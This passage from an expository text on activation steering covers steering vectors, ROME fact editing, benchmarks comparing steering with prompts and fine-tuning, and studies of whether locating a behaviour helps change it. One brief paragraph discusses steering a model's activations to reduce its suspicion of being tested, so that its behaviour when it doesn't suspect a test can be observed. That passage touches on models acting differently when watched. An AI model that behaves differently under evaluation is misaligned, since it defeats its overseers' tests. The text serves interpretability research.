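$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Setting the strength $\alpha$ to 0 restores the original model.

### Adding, removing and clamping

In the earlier politeness example, the neutral average was (1, 1) and the difference of means was (2, 0). With that difference as $\mathbf{v}$ and a strength of 1, a neutral activation becomes

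$$(1,1) + 1\times(2,0) = (3,1)$$

which is the polite average. A strength of −1 gives (−1, 1) and pushes the model away from politeness.

The method also works on the long neutral text whose activation was (4, 4). Adding $\mathbf{v}$ gives (6, 4), the activation a polite text of that length would have. The probe direction (1, −1) works less well. Adding it twice to (1, 1) gives (3, −1), where the first number is right but the second is 2 too low.

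A developer who wants to get rid of a behaviour can *remove* its direction instead. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, here (1, 0), she computes

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

To *clamp* the direction, she sets the activation's position along it to a fixed value $c$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (c - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

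Removal is therefore clamping with $c = 0$. Both are still additions of a vector, but the strength now depends on the activation.

| Text | Activation | Add (2, 0) | Remove | Clamp at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Polite | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Long and neutral | (4, 4) | (6, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) |

Adding makes a polite text more polite, while clamping leaves it unchanged. Removal sets the first number to 0, which takes the polite text past the neutral average of 1. Removal and clamping also erase any other information in the first number, which in the last row is the length of the text.

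With a sparse autoencoder, the developer can clamp one feature to a value $c$ by adding $(c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to the model's activations, where $f_i$ is the feature's current activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a high value. The model then kept bringing up the bridge.

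### Where to take the vector from and where to add it

The formula leaves several choices open, and developers mostly settle them by trial.

One choice in making a steering vector is which activations to average. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that varying only this choice substantially changed how well steering worked in tests on three models. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour, whether or not the text already showed it. For steering towards patient diners, this suggests using the activation just before "warmed" in *The soup was cold, so she warmed it up*, rather than an average over a finished story.

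Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose a layer by testing every layer in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on seven behaviours including sycophancy and refusal. Each test added and subtracted the steering vector and measured how much the probability of the target answer changed. The best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through three of the models but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5, a difference the procedure does not explain.

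Most methods add the vector at every token the model generates. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added it only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, steering at a single token often kept much of the effect and did less damage to the model's other abilities. In their example, steering towards refusal at the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it went on refusing without further steering. Brief steering also changed how models formatted a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu don't know whether the influence lasts because of the text the model has already generated or because of a lasting change in its internal state.

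### Strength and side effects

The strength $\alpha$ needs the most care. In the politeness example, a strength of 5 turns (1, 1) into (11, 1), which is far from the activations of any ordinary text. The later layers then receive an input unlike any they were trained on.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered models towards yoga at different strengths. At a moderate strength, a model asked about its next holiday wrote about yoga retreats in Costa Rica. At the highest strengths, every method they tried produced repetition. One produced "Yoga" over and over, and an ordinary steering vector produced repeated uses of the word "initially".

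Weaker steering can do damage that nobody notices by reading a few outputs. Raj therefore set a limit on lost ability before choosing the strength $\alpha$. He measured each model on three tests of knowledge and common sense, and allowed a strength only if he could be fairly confident that no score had fallen by more than the limit, which was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then fixed the most effective allowed strength and tested it on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction and all three abilities stayed within the limit. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour) gave 56 combinations.

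| Allowed loss | Combinations with any usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behaviour itself carried over well. Most failures at the strictest budget came from the ability tests, and some of those may be noise, since a one-point change is hard to measure with 1,500 questions.

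The settings chosen for a three-point loss also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, which the budget did not cover, by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations, but the average was still more than three times the loss he had allowed elsewhere. A budget protects only the abilities it measures, and OpenAI's release tests had the same weakness before the sycophantic update to ChatGPT.

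A vector can also work on multiple-choice questions but fail when the model writes full answers. In Raj's tests with full answers, sycophancy vectors could raise or lower sycophancy, but hallucination vectors raised the rate of invented claims, as scored by a judge model, whether he added or subtracted them.

### How little a working vector requires

To make a difference-of-means vector, a developer needs labelled examples and a way to score the result. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 examples per concept. Another language model wrote the examples that showed the concept, for less than a cent. To steer a model towards politeness, for example, the developer has to be able to tell polite text from neutral text, but doesn't need to know how the model represents politeness or uses that representation.

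Raj compared his vectors with random ones of the same length, and with vectors made from the same pairs of examples but with the labels swapped in about half of them. His vectors raised the probability of the target answer by 12.4 points on average. The controls had almost no effect, so the labels matter, and the models weren't just reacting to any change in their activations.

A vector that works may not be the model's own representation of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues compared the directions in which different methods pushed a model for the same topic. Edits made with the logit lens were nearly at right angles to those made with sparse autoencoders, even when both succeeded, so at least one of them worked without being the direction for the topic. In terms of the four grades of understanding, a steering vector needs a name, which the developer chooses, and a place, which she finds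 by trial.

### Early comparisons with prompts and fine-tuning

AxBench tested whether vectors can compete with simpler methods. Wu and colleagues took descriptions of 500 concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder features and tried to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, bring each concept into their answers to ordinary requests. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for addressing the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets

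$$\frac{3}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac11} = 1.5$$

and an answer with a zero anywhere gets zero, so a model can't do well by chanting the name of the concept. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the requests and scored the best one on the other half.

They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

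| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| Low-rank adapter | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
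| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best, and the sparse autoencoders did badly at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the autoencoders' machine-written labels, which often describe single words rather than broader ideas. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst tools for steering, as one would expect from the direction (1, −1). For every method that adds a vector, increasing the strength made the answers address the request less well.

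Bhalla and colleagues argued that few researchers had measured whether interpretability gives people control over models, though many justify it on that basis. They proposed judging an explanation by what happens when someone acts on it. If a feature stands for coffee, turning it up should make the model produce coherent text about coffee.

The logit lens turns an activation into a score for each token. To apply this test to it, they raised the score of a token such as "coffee" and converted the scores back into an activation. For sparse autoencoders, they set the chosen feature to $\alpha$ times the largest feature activation and rebuilt the activation from the edited features. They used ten simple topics, 210 open-ended prompts and four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and checked whether the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens.

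The logit lens and a trained version of it worked best, getting the topic into roughly 50% and 60% of outputs while keeping the text nearly as coherent as normal. Probes had classified every test sentence correctly but needed much larger edits, probably because they had learned accidental differences between the sentences. Some features had misleading labels, such as one labelled as references to coffee that sometimes responded to beans. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than all of these methods in the three models that could follow instructions. On harder targets such as religious language, the steered text sometimes became absurd, and one output included the claim that the piano "is actually a Christian Muslim".

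By this standard, the explanations were partly right, since turning up a feature often had the effect expected from its label, but they weren't a good way to control the model.

### What newer methods have changed

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) later investigated why prompts work better than steering vectors. In *Steer Like the LLM*, they treated a prompt as a kind of activation steering. They ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other, token by token. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes the activations equally at every token.

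They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)\,\mathbf{v}$$

In one version, training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$, $b$ and $\mathbf{v}$ until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. If $\mathbf{w}$ is (0, 1) and $b$ is −1, the activation (1, 1) stays the same, while (1, 3) has $2\mathbf{v}$ added to it. The best of these methods compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of personas.

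This is an advance, and it came from studying what prompts do inside a model. But AxBench measures only two side effects, straying from the request and losing fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 23 methods and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Several newer methods again made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but they all had more side effects overall than prompting, at least when all side effects were weighted equally.

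In their figures for the smaller Gemma 2 model, on the same scale from 0 to 2, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered the score for addressing the request by 0.11. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, applied at every layer, raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered the request score by 0.48. Difference of means raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered the request score by 0.27.

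How well a vector steers a model also depends on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that on the larger Gemma 2 model, prompting scored about 3.0 for both broad and narrow targets. Difference of means scored 2.76 on the broadest targets and 0.07 on the narrowest, and a vector trained on examples fell from 2.94 to 1.72. So a developer who wants a generally cheerful model may do about as well with a vector as with a prompt, but one who wants a particular kind of cheerful remark probably won't.

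### RealControlBench

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found the widest gap between prompts and vectors. It tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on following instructions, using tools, solving mathematics problems, reasoning more briefly, and judging whether computer commands are safe.

For the instruction tests, the researchers made each vector from 100 questions, with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase" at the end. They then added the vector while the model answered new questions without the instruction. An answer counted as a success only if it met the constraint, made sense and addressed the question. Prompting succeeded in 89.9% to 95.6% of cases, depending on the model, while the best steering method succeeded in 28.0% to 39.3%. The comparison favoured steering, because the researchers chose each steering method's layer and strength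 using the same questions on which they reported results.

The averages combine very different results. The four methods that add a vector to the residual stream got lowercase answers 79% to 89.5% of the time. For answers of exactly one sentence, the best result was 71% in Qwen3-8B but 13% in Gemma 2. No steering method got a model to finish with the exact words "Hope this helps!", even though 650 of Qwen's 1,152 attention heads perfectly distinguished prompts that asked for this ending from prompts that didn't.

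One likely reason is that a constant push suits a property every word can have, such as being lowercase, while a fixed ending requires particular words at a specific point. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and Zhu changed the format of final answers with a push at a single early token.

Steering did better in other cases, but never by much. On a set of 280 mathematics problems, the best vector raised Qwen's accuracy from 81.4% to 84.3%, while a prompt lowered it to 79.3%. The gain didn't carry over to a second set of problems. When the aim was to shorten Qwen's reasoning, a prompt shortened it by 41.5% and the best vector shortened it by 3.2%. In Llama 3.1, one vector shortened the reasoning by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%.

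The benchmark mostly reports control and lost ability side by side. In a mathematical appendix, Cai and colleagues combine them into one aim, which resembles the rule that Raj applied in practice: get as much of the target behaviour as possible while losing no more than a set amount of ability. They also derive a limit on what a prompt can achieve. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the target behaviour's score at some activation, and let $\mathbf{g}_\perp$ be the part of it that remains after discarding every direction that affects ability. For a small change of length at most $B$ that leaves ability alone,

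$$\text{gain} \le B\,\|\mathbf{g}_\perp\|$$

Suppose the score rises by 3 for each unit of the first number and by 4 for each unit of the second, and that ability depends only on the second number. Then $\mathbf{g}$ is (3, 4) and $\mathbf{g}_\perp$ is (3, 0). A shift of length 2 that leaves ability unchanged can raise the score by at most 6, and the steering vector (2, 0) does so. If a prompt's whole effect amounts to such a shift at the same place, it can't raise the score by more than that. If ability were allowed to change, a shift of length 2 could raise the score by 10.

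Prompts clearly outperform vectors in the benchmark, although it comes with a proof that vectors can match them. The proof makes assumptions that real prompts break. A prompt adds tokens that every later layer can attend to, so its effect may not reduce to one shift at one layer. Cai and colleagues show that if these extra contributions are large enough, no single vector at that layer can match the prompt. They don't claim to have shown that this is why prompts won in their experiments. The best vector may also differ between texts, but developers normally use the same one for all of them.

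### Why not train for the behaviour instead

Nina Panickssery, who helped to develop the form of difference-of-means steering that Raj tested, argues that it seems naive to train a model at great expense and then adjust its activations by hand. Experience in AI suggests that general methods that use more computation usually work better than hand-made fixes. A developer who wants a different behaviour could train for it directly by finding better data or changing the reward.

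She replies that some changes may be hard to express in a prompt or a dataset. Training, which uses an enormous amount of computation, has given the model a rich set of its own concepts. Sometimes the clearest way to specify a change may be in terms of those concepts, even if nobody knows beforehand how to put the change into words.

Steering and training a low-rank adapter can change activations in nearly the same way. A rank-1 adapter adds $\mathbf{a}\,(\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{h})$ to an activation $\mathbf{h}$. If $\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is about 1 for every text, the adapter adds nearly the same vector $\mathbf{a}$ each time, as steering does. Training could find such a $\mathbf{b}$ because language models tend to have directions along which their activations are large and almost constant. The two methods differ mainly in how they find the change, since steering averages labelled examples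 and adapter training uses gradient descent.

On that question, AxBench supports the objection. ReFT-r1 and difference of means both steer with a single vector, but ReFT-r1, which is trained, scored more than twice as high. LoReFT, the best method after prompting, also edits activations rather than weights, but it learns the edit through training. Yang and colleagues likewise found that trained interventions generally balanced effects and side effects better. The evidence is still thin because few studies include fine-tuning. As *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out, most compare steering methods with one another or with prompts.

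Panickssery's reply is harder to test because AxBench and RealControlBench cover only what people can already put into words. AxBench starts from written descriptions of concepts, and RealControlBench's instructions are sentences. Difference-of-means vectors also fit her argument poorly, because a developer who has examples of a behaviour could train on those examples instead. Sparse autoencoder features fit it better because they come from the model without anyone describing them first, but they have been among the weakest steering tools so far.

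### When a vector is the better tool

Vectors have advantages in some situations, such as when a request goes against a model's default behavior. Models usually put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Zhu and Zhu found that prompts worked well for getting the box, but steering worked better for getting the answer in plain text. Steering also had more effect on safety. Prompts did well on sentiment and politeness, so a developer who wants polite replies would do best to try a prompt first.

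She can also adjust a vector's strength. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 or 0.4 gives slightly different amounts of politeness, whereas the instruction "be a bit more polite" has no such scale. She can change the setting for each user without training a new model. Some methods need very little data. Yang and colleagues found that difference of means had a small effect even with all the data, but kept much of it with only a few examples, while low-rank adapters needed more.

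Changing activations may also help when a prompt would spoil the result. For example, a developer may want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, but telling it that it isn't being tested may well make it suspicious. If she has access to the model's activations, she can try to reduce the suspicion there directly.

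## Whether finding a pattern shows how to change it

A developer who steers with vectors usually picks the layer by trying several. The two-stage pipeline is meant to shorten this search by finding where the model determines a behaviour, then changing it there. The best-known early attempt targeted facts, which are convenient because it is easy to check whether the model's answer has changed.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

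Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching that needs only one sentence. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". The researchers ran it once as normal and saved the activations. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Then they repeated the noisy run but restored one saved activation, at one layer and one token. The effect of that activation is

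$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks mattered much more than attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

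To test this, they built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in one of those blocks. ROME treats the matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a *key*, a vector identifying the subject, into a *value*, a vector holding facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the matrix has to return a new value $\mathbf{v}_*$ for the key $\mathbf{k}_*$. Apart from a correction for how keys overlap in ordinary text, the edit is

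$$\hat W = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)\,\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}}{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

Suppose the first number in a value means Seattle and the second means Paris. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), the key for the Louvre is (0, 1), and $W$ returns every key unchanged. The new value should be (0, 1), so

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

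The Space Needle now gives (0, 1), which is Paris, and the Louvre still does too. But the output for another Seattle landmark with the key (0.8, 0.6) would change from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), so that landmark would also move to Paris.

In a real model, nobody knows which numbers mean Paris. ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector $\mathbf{v}_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it.

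In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME's edits made the false answer more likely than the true one for 99.9% of the facts tested and 99.1% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was more likely 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the target facts just as reliably, but afterward the true answer was more likely for only 10.3% of the similar subjects.

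Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL. On average, edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made in the middle layers at the last token of the name, roughly the location tracing had identified. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

### Fact by fact, the link disappears

That agreement was between averages over many facts. If one fact sits at layer 3 and another at layer 18, an average can't show whether each is easiest to edit at its own layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J already got right. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits.

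For each fact, the study measured the tracing effect at each of nine layers and how well a ROME edit worked there. The success score was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, success correlated at −0.13 with the tracing effect, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

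They then measured how much of the variation in success the tracing effect and the choice of layer could explain. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, where edits did worse. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer, and the 94.7% doesn't show that finding the right layer is crucial. The consistently high scores at the other layers also left little for tracing to predict. This weakens the case for the two-stage pipeline, since a developer who can succeed at almost any layer doesn't need to find the right one. The result also held when Hase and colleagues scored edits on rephrased prompts or on damage to similar subjects, and when they used other ways of locating facts.

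Hase and colleagues also tested erasing a fact, where location might matter more because an old fact has to be removed from where it is, while a new one could go anywhere. They tested three other variants of the task too, and used fine-tuning and MEMIT as well as ROME. Once the layer was known, the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

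Their explanation starts from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. An edit at one layer can therefore outweigh what several others contribute. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They leave this as a hypothesis, partly because reordering a model's layers damages it badly, which suggests that where information enters should matter.

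Causal tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. So knowing the rough location may have helped, even though knowing the exact layer didn't. The experiments covered only short factual statements and models of at most 6 billion parameters. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) similarly reports that knowing where information was located added little to forecasts of what steering vectors would do.

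### One wrong sign in five models

Agarwal and colleagues' study of sign errors gives the most detailed picture of how being able to locate a pattern differs from being able to steer it. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B calculates the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which involves many alternating plus and minus signs. It gets every product and sum right but writes one minus sign where there should be a plus, so it answers 323 instead of 83. The second task was integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign with each use.

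The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign. At every layer, they used the logit lens to measure the written sign's *lead*, which is its logit minus the other sign's. Among errors with a clear lead at the end, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. The lead mostly peaked late for correct signs too, so the late layers produce both correct and incorrect signs.

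They then measured how much each feed-forward block adds to the lead. In four of the models, a few late layers stood out, such as layers 77 and 79 of 80 in Llama. Some were *stamps*, which push towards a minus regardless of what the model is about to write. Others were *amplifiers*, which add to whichever sign is already ahead. Qwen had two stamps, with a layer between them that pushed back when the model was writing a plus.

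The sign direction $\mathbf{d}$ came from the model's final step, by subtracting the vector that scores "+" from the one that scores "−" and scaling the result to length 1. At two late layers, the researchers replaced the layer's output $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction. The main tests used $\alpha = 3$, which turns a position of 2 along the direction into −4. The table shows results for the held-out test cases, except in the second column, which covers all the determinant errors with a clear lead.

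| Model | Determinant errors that peak late | Minus errors reversed, determinants | Minus errors reversed, integration | Correct minuses broken, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 41% | 54% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 93% | 97% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 70% | 59% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 4% | 4% | 1% |

Phi-4 had the latest peaks and was by far the hardest to steer. The highest rate, 93%, comes from 13 changes in only 14 cases. With the earlier batch included, Llama's rate on integration is 81%, still far above 4%. A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs.

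The last column shows that subtracting the direction removes minus signs, including correct ones. In Llama, it made nearly all the correct minus signs wrong but left all the correct plus signs intact. Subtracting the direction therefore can't make a model better at mathematics unless somebody already knows which signs are wrong. Even among Llama's 42 reversals on determinants, 9 turned a correct sign into a wrong one.

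Location did matter for this intervention. When the researchers applied it to one layer at a time in Llama with $\alpha = 2$, it produced 32 reversals in 204 cases at layer 79 and 2 at layer 50. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because the direction comes from the model's final step and middle layers may not write along it yet.

Agarwal and colleagues fixed six predictions for each model before scoring the held-back cases, and 29 of these had a pass mark. They count 23 as met, including one on steering Llama that they added later and label exploratory. Four of the six failures narrowly missed the pass mark in Gemma, where the layers they had committed to were not the best ones. They correctly predicted that steering would fail in Phi-4, but they had set that pass mark after working on earlier cases and other models. They say they could not have predicted from the location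 of the sign which model would resist steering.

### Why Phi-4 resists

Phi-4 gives its wrong signs a much larger lead over the correct ones than the other models do. On the determinant errors in the earlier batch, the median lead was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and less in Mistral. A lead of 6 logits makes the wrong sign about 400 times as likely as the correct one, while a lead of 17.8 makes it about 54 million times as likely. Steering with $\alpha = 3$ cut Phi-4's lead to a little over half, which would leave the median case at about 10 logits. The only two errors that changed in that batch had started with leads of 3.5 and 3.75.

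The sign also doesn't depend on the two layers the researchers steered. About fifteen of Phi-4's late feed-forward blocks push towards the written sign, and the two steered layers supply only 19% of that push on determinants. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen blocks with average values reduced the lead by just 1.34 logits.

Agarwal and colleagues call this redundancy, meaning that many layers write the same sign, so the model can lose some of them without changing its answer. But if most of the lead remains after all fifteen are disabled, something else must be maintaining it, either other components that compensate or a part of the process that the measurements missed. Arguably, the sign in Phi-4 was never well located, because the researchers had found when the lead peaks and which layers add to it, but not a set of layers that the answer depends on. In Llama, by contrast, disabling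 five late layers together cut the lead by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integration.

The timing measure is also weak evidence of location. The last layers have to determine the next token in any model, and Meng and colleagues had already called strong effects just before the prediction unsurprising. So the study shows that locating a behaviour in this common way doesn't guarantee that we can control it. A stricter test, which disables the supposed location and checks whether the behaviour goes away, would have given some warning that steering would fail in Phi-4. But it would also have wrongly suggested that steering would fail in Mistral, where steering worked even though disabling the late layers together had little effect.

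At $\alpha = 12$, steering one layer along Phi-4's direction changed 12 of 57 determinant errors, and steering another changed 29 of 40 integration errors. Choosing a separate strength for each case changed about half of a small determinant sample, but this required measurements on each case that a developer wouldn't normally have.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that this kind of steering works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Their results fit this poorly, since Llama had the highest rate of reversals even though its layer 79 is the clearest amplifier in the study. The size of the lead and the number of layers behind it better explain Phi-4's results.

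### Do clearer features steer better?

Knowing what a feature represents is a deeper understanding than knowing where in the model a behaviour is determined, so it may be a better guide to steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 90 sparse autoencoders across three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity.

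The researchers scored interpretability by having a language model describe what activates each feature, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. More accurate predictions gave the feature a higher score. To score steering, they shifted activations along feature directions and used AxBench's overall score.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Take any two of the 90 autoencoders and ask whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Across all 4,005 pairs,

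$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}} = 0.298$$

The more interpretable autoencoder was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The link was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, with about 50 features active per token, where the more interpretable one steered better in roughly 77% of pairs. The link disappeared among autoencoders with more than 500 active features.

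A different way of choosing features worked much better. Wang and colleagues amplified one feature at a time, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and kept the features with the largest effects. In Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, and the other two models also improved considerably. This test finds features that affect the model's output, whether or not anyone can say what they represent.

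The paper's summary adds that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among these chosen features. This claim rests on a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and each autoencoder's percentage improvement from the selection, not its final score. The more interpretable autoencoders may have improved no more than the others and still have higher final scores.

The interpretability score also covers only what activates a feature, while steering depends on how the feature changes the output. The study therefore doesn't show how well features would steer the model if their descriptions also covered those effects.

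### The right place and the wrong tool

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) reports that steering failed at a place in a model that had passed a causal test. The model had 25.7 million parameters and was trained to answer questions about cause and effect. On some unfamiliar problems, it followed a misleading correlation even though a linear probe could read the causal structure from its activations. In the causal test, Xun replaced the activations for the evidence at two middle layers with those from a matching run, which restored an average of 89% of the target change in behaviour.

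Xun then tried to get the same result by adding a direction at that site. The criterion, fixed in advance, was that the model's constant pull towards the misleading answer had to fall from 0.382 to 0.08 or less. Adding the direction more strongly reduced the pull further, but only to 0.264. Making a new direction for each problem worked hardly better than using a fixed one.

Replacing the activations can change every number at the site independently, while adding a direction moves them along one line. The experiment suggests that even a causally tested location may need a more complex change than a steering vector can make. But the two stages used different measures, so the 89% and the fall in the pull aren't directly comparable.

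In other cases, finding a simple direction is enough to change the behaviour. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, compared the activations of translated sentences and found a direction that separates two languages. Adding it changed the language of the output in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. In one setting with Qwen 3.5-2B, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after a random change of the same size.

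Srivastav still had to find by trial which layers worked, and these varied with the model and with which language he was steering toward. In that Qwen model, steering from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, while steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range. Knowing a single place where the model represents language wouldn't have let him predict this difference.

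### When steering works for the wrong reason

Researchers often also argue in reverse, concluding that a behaviour was located in one part of a model because changing that part changed the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention blocks. Adding a difference-of-means vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful.

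Wang and Veitch first ran a check that seemed to confirm the location. They made vectors in the same way for 16 randomly chosen heads, repeated this 16 times, and found that the random heads did much worse.

But a difference of means may not be the best edit for a given head, so the researchers trained an edit for the chosen heads to favour truthful answers over false ones, using a loss similar to the one in direct preference optimisation. At the 16 located heads, the trained edit worked about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. At the random heads, it was often just as good. They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 were each enough on their own. None of the 5 had stood out in the probe's results.

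So a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model represents truthfulness. The trained edits could use any route from their heads to a truthful answer, even one the model doesn't normally take. This may also help explain Hase and colleagues' result, because ROME uses gradient descent to search for a new value that works at whichever layer it is given. The choice of heads did matter for the untrained vectors, which suggests that knowing the location helps more when the intervention is crude.

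Joshi and colleagues give three reasons why a vector that works may not represent what its name suggests. One is that it may mix several concepts. A difference of means does this when the two sets of texts differ in more than one way. For example, if a developer makes a patience vector from stories in which the patient diners all happen to be eating alone, the vector may also make the model write about people eating alone.

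The vector may also be one of many that have the same effect. Suppose the probability that the diner warms up her soup depends only on the sum of two numbers in an activation. Adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) then changes that probability by the same amount, although the first two vectors are at right angles. They can't all be the direction along which the model represents patience, and we can't choose between them by looking at the output.

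The vector may also work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, one number inside the model might track patience but be ignored by later layers. Another might stay at 0 in all ordinary text but make the model write "warmed" if it rose. Raising the second number would change the story without changing anything the model uses to write about patient people. Barez and colleagues give the same warning, and conclude that steering is evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, an explanation of the behaviour.

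To get stronger evidence, Joshi and colleagues suggest testing whether a vector works on different kinds of text, whether its effects stay limited to the concept, and whether it combines with other changes as the proposed explanation predicts. Producing a behaviour by intervening on a supposed mechanism doesn't show that the model needs that mechanism, so researchers can also disable it and see whether the behaviour stops. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attributed this partly to loose vocabulary, such as "encodes", and not to unreliable results.

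### What this rules out

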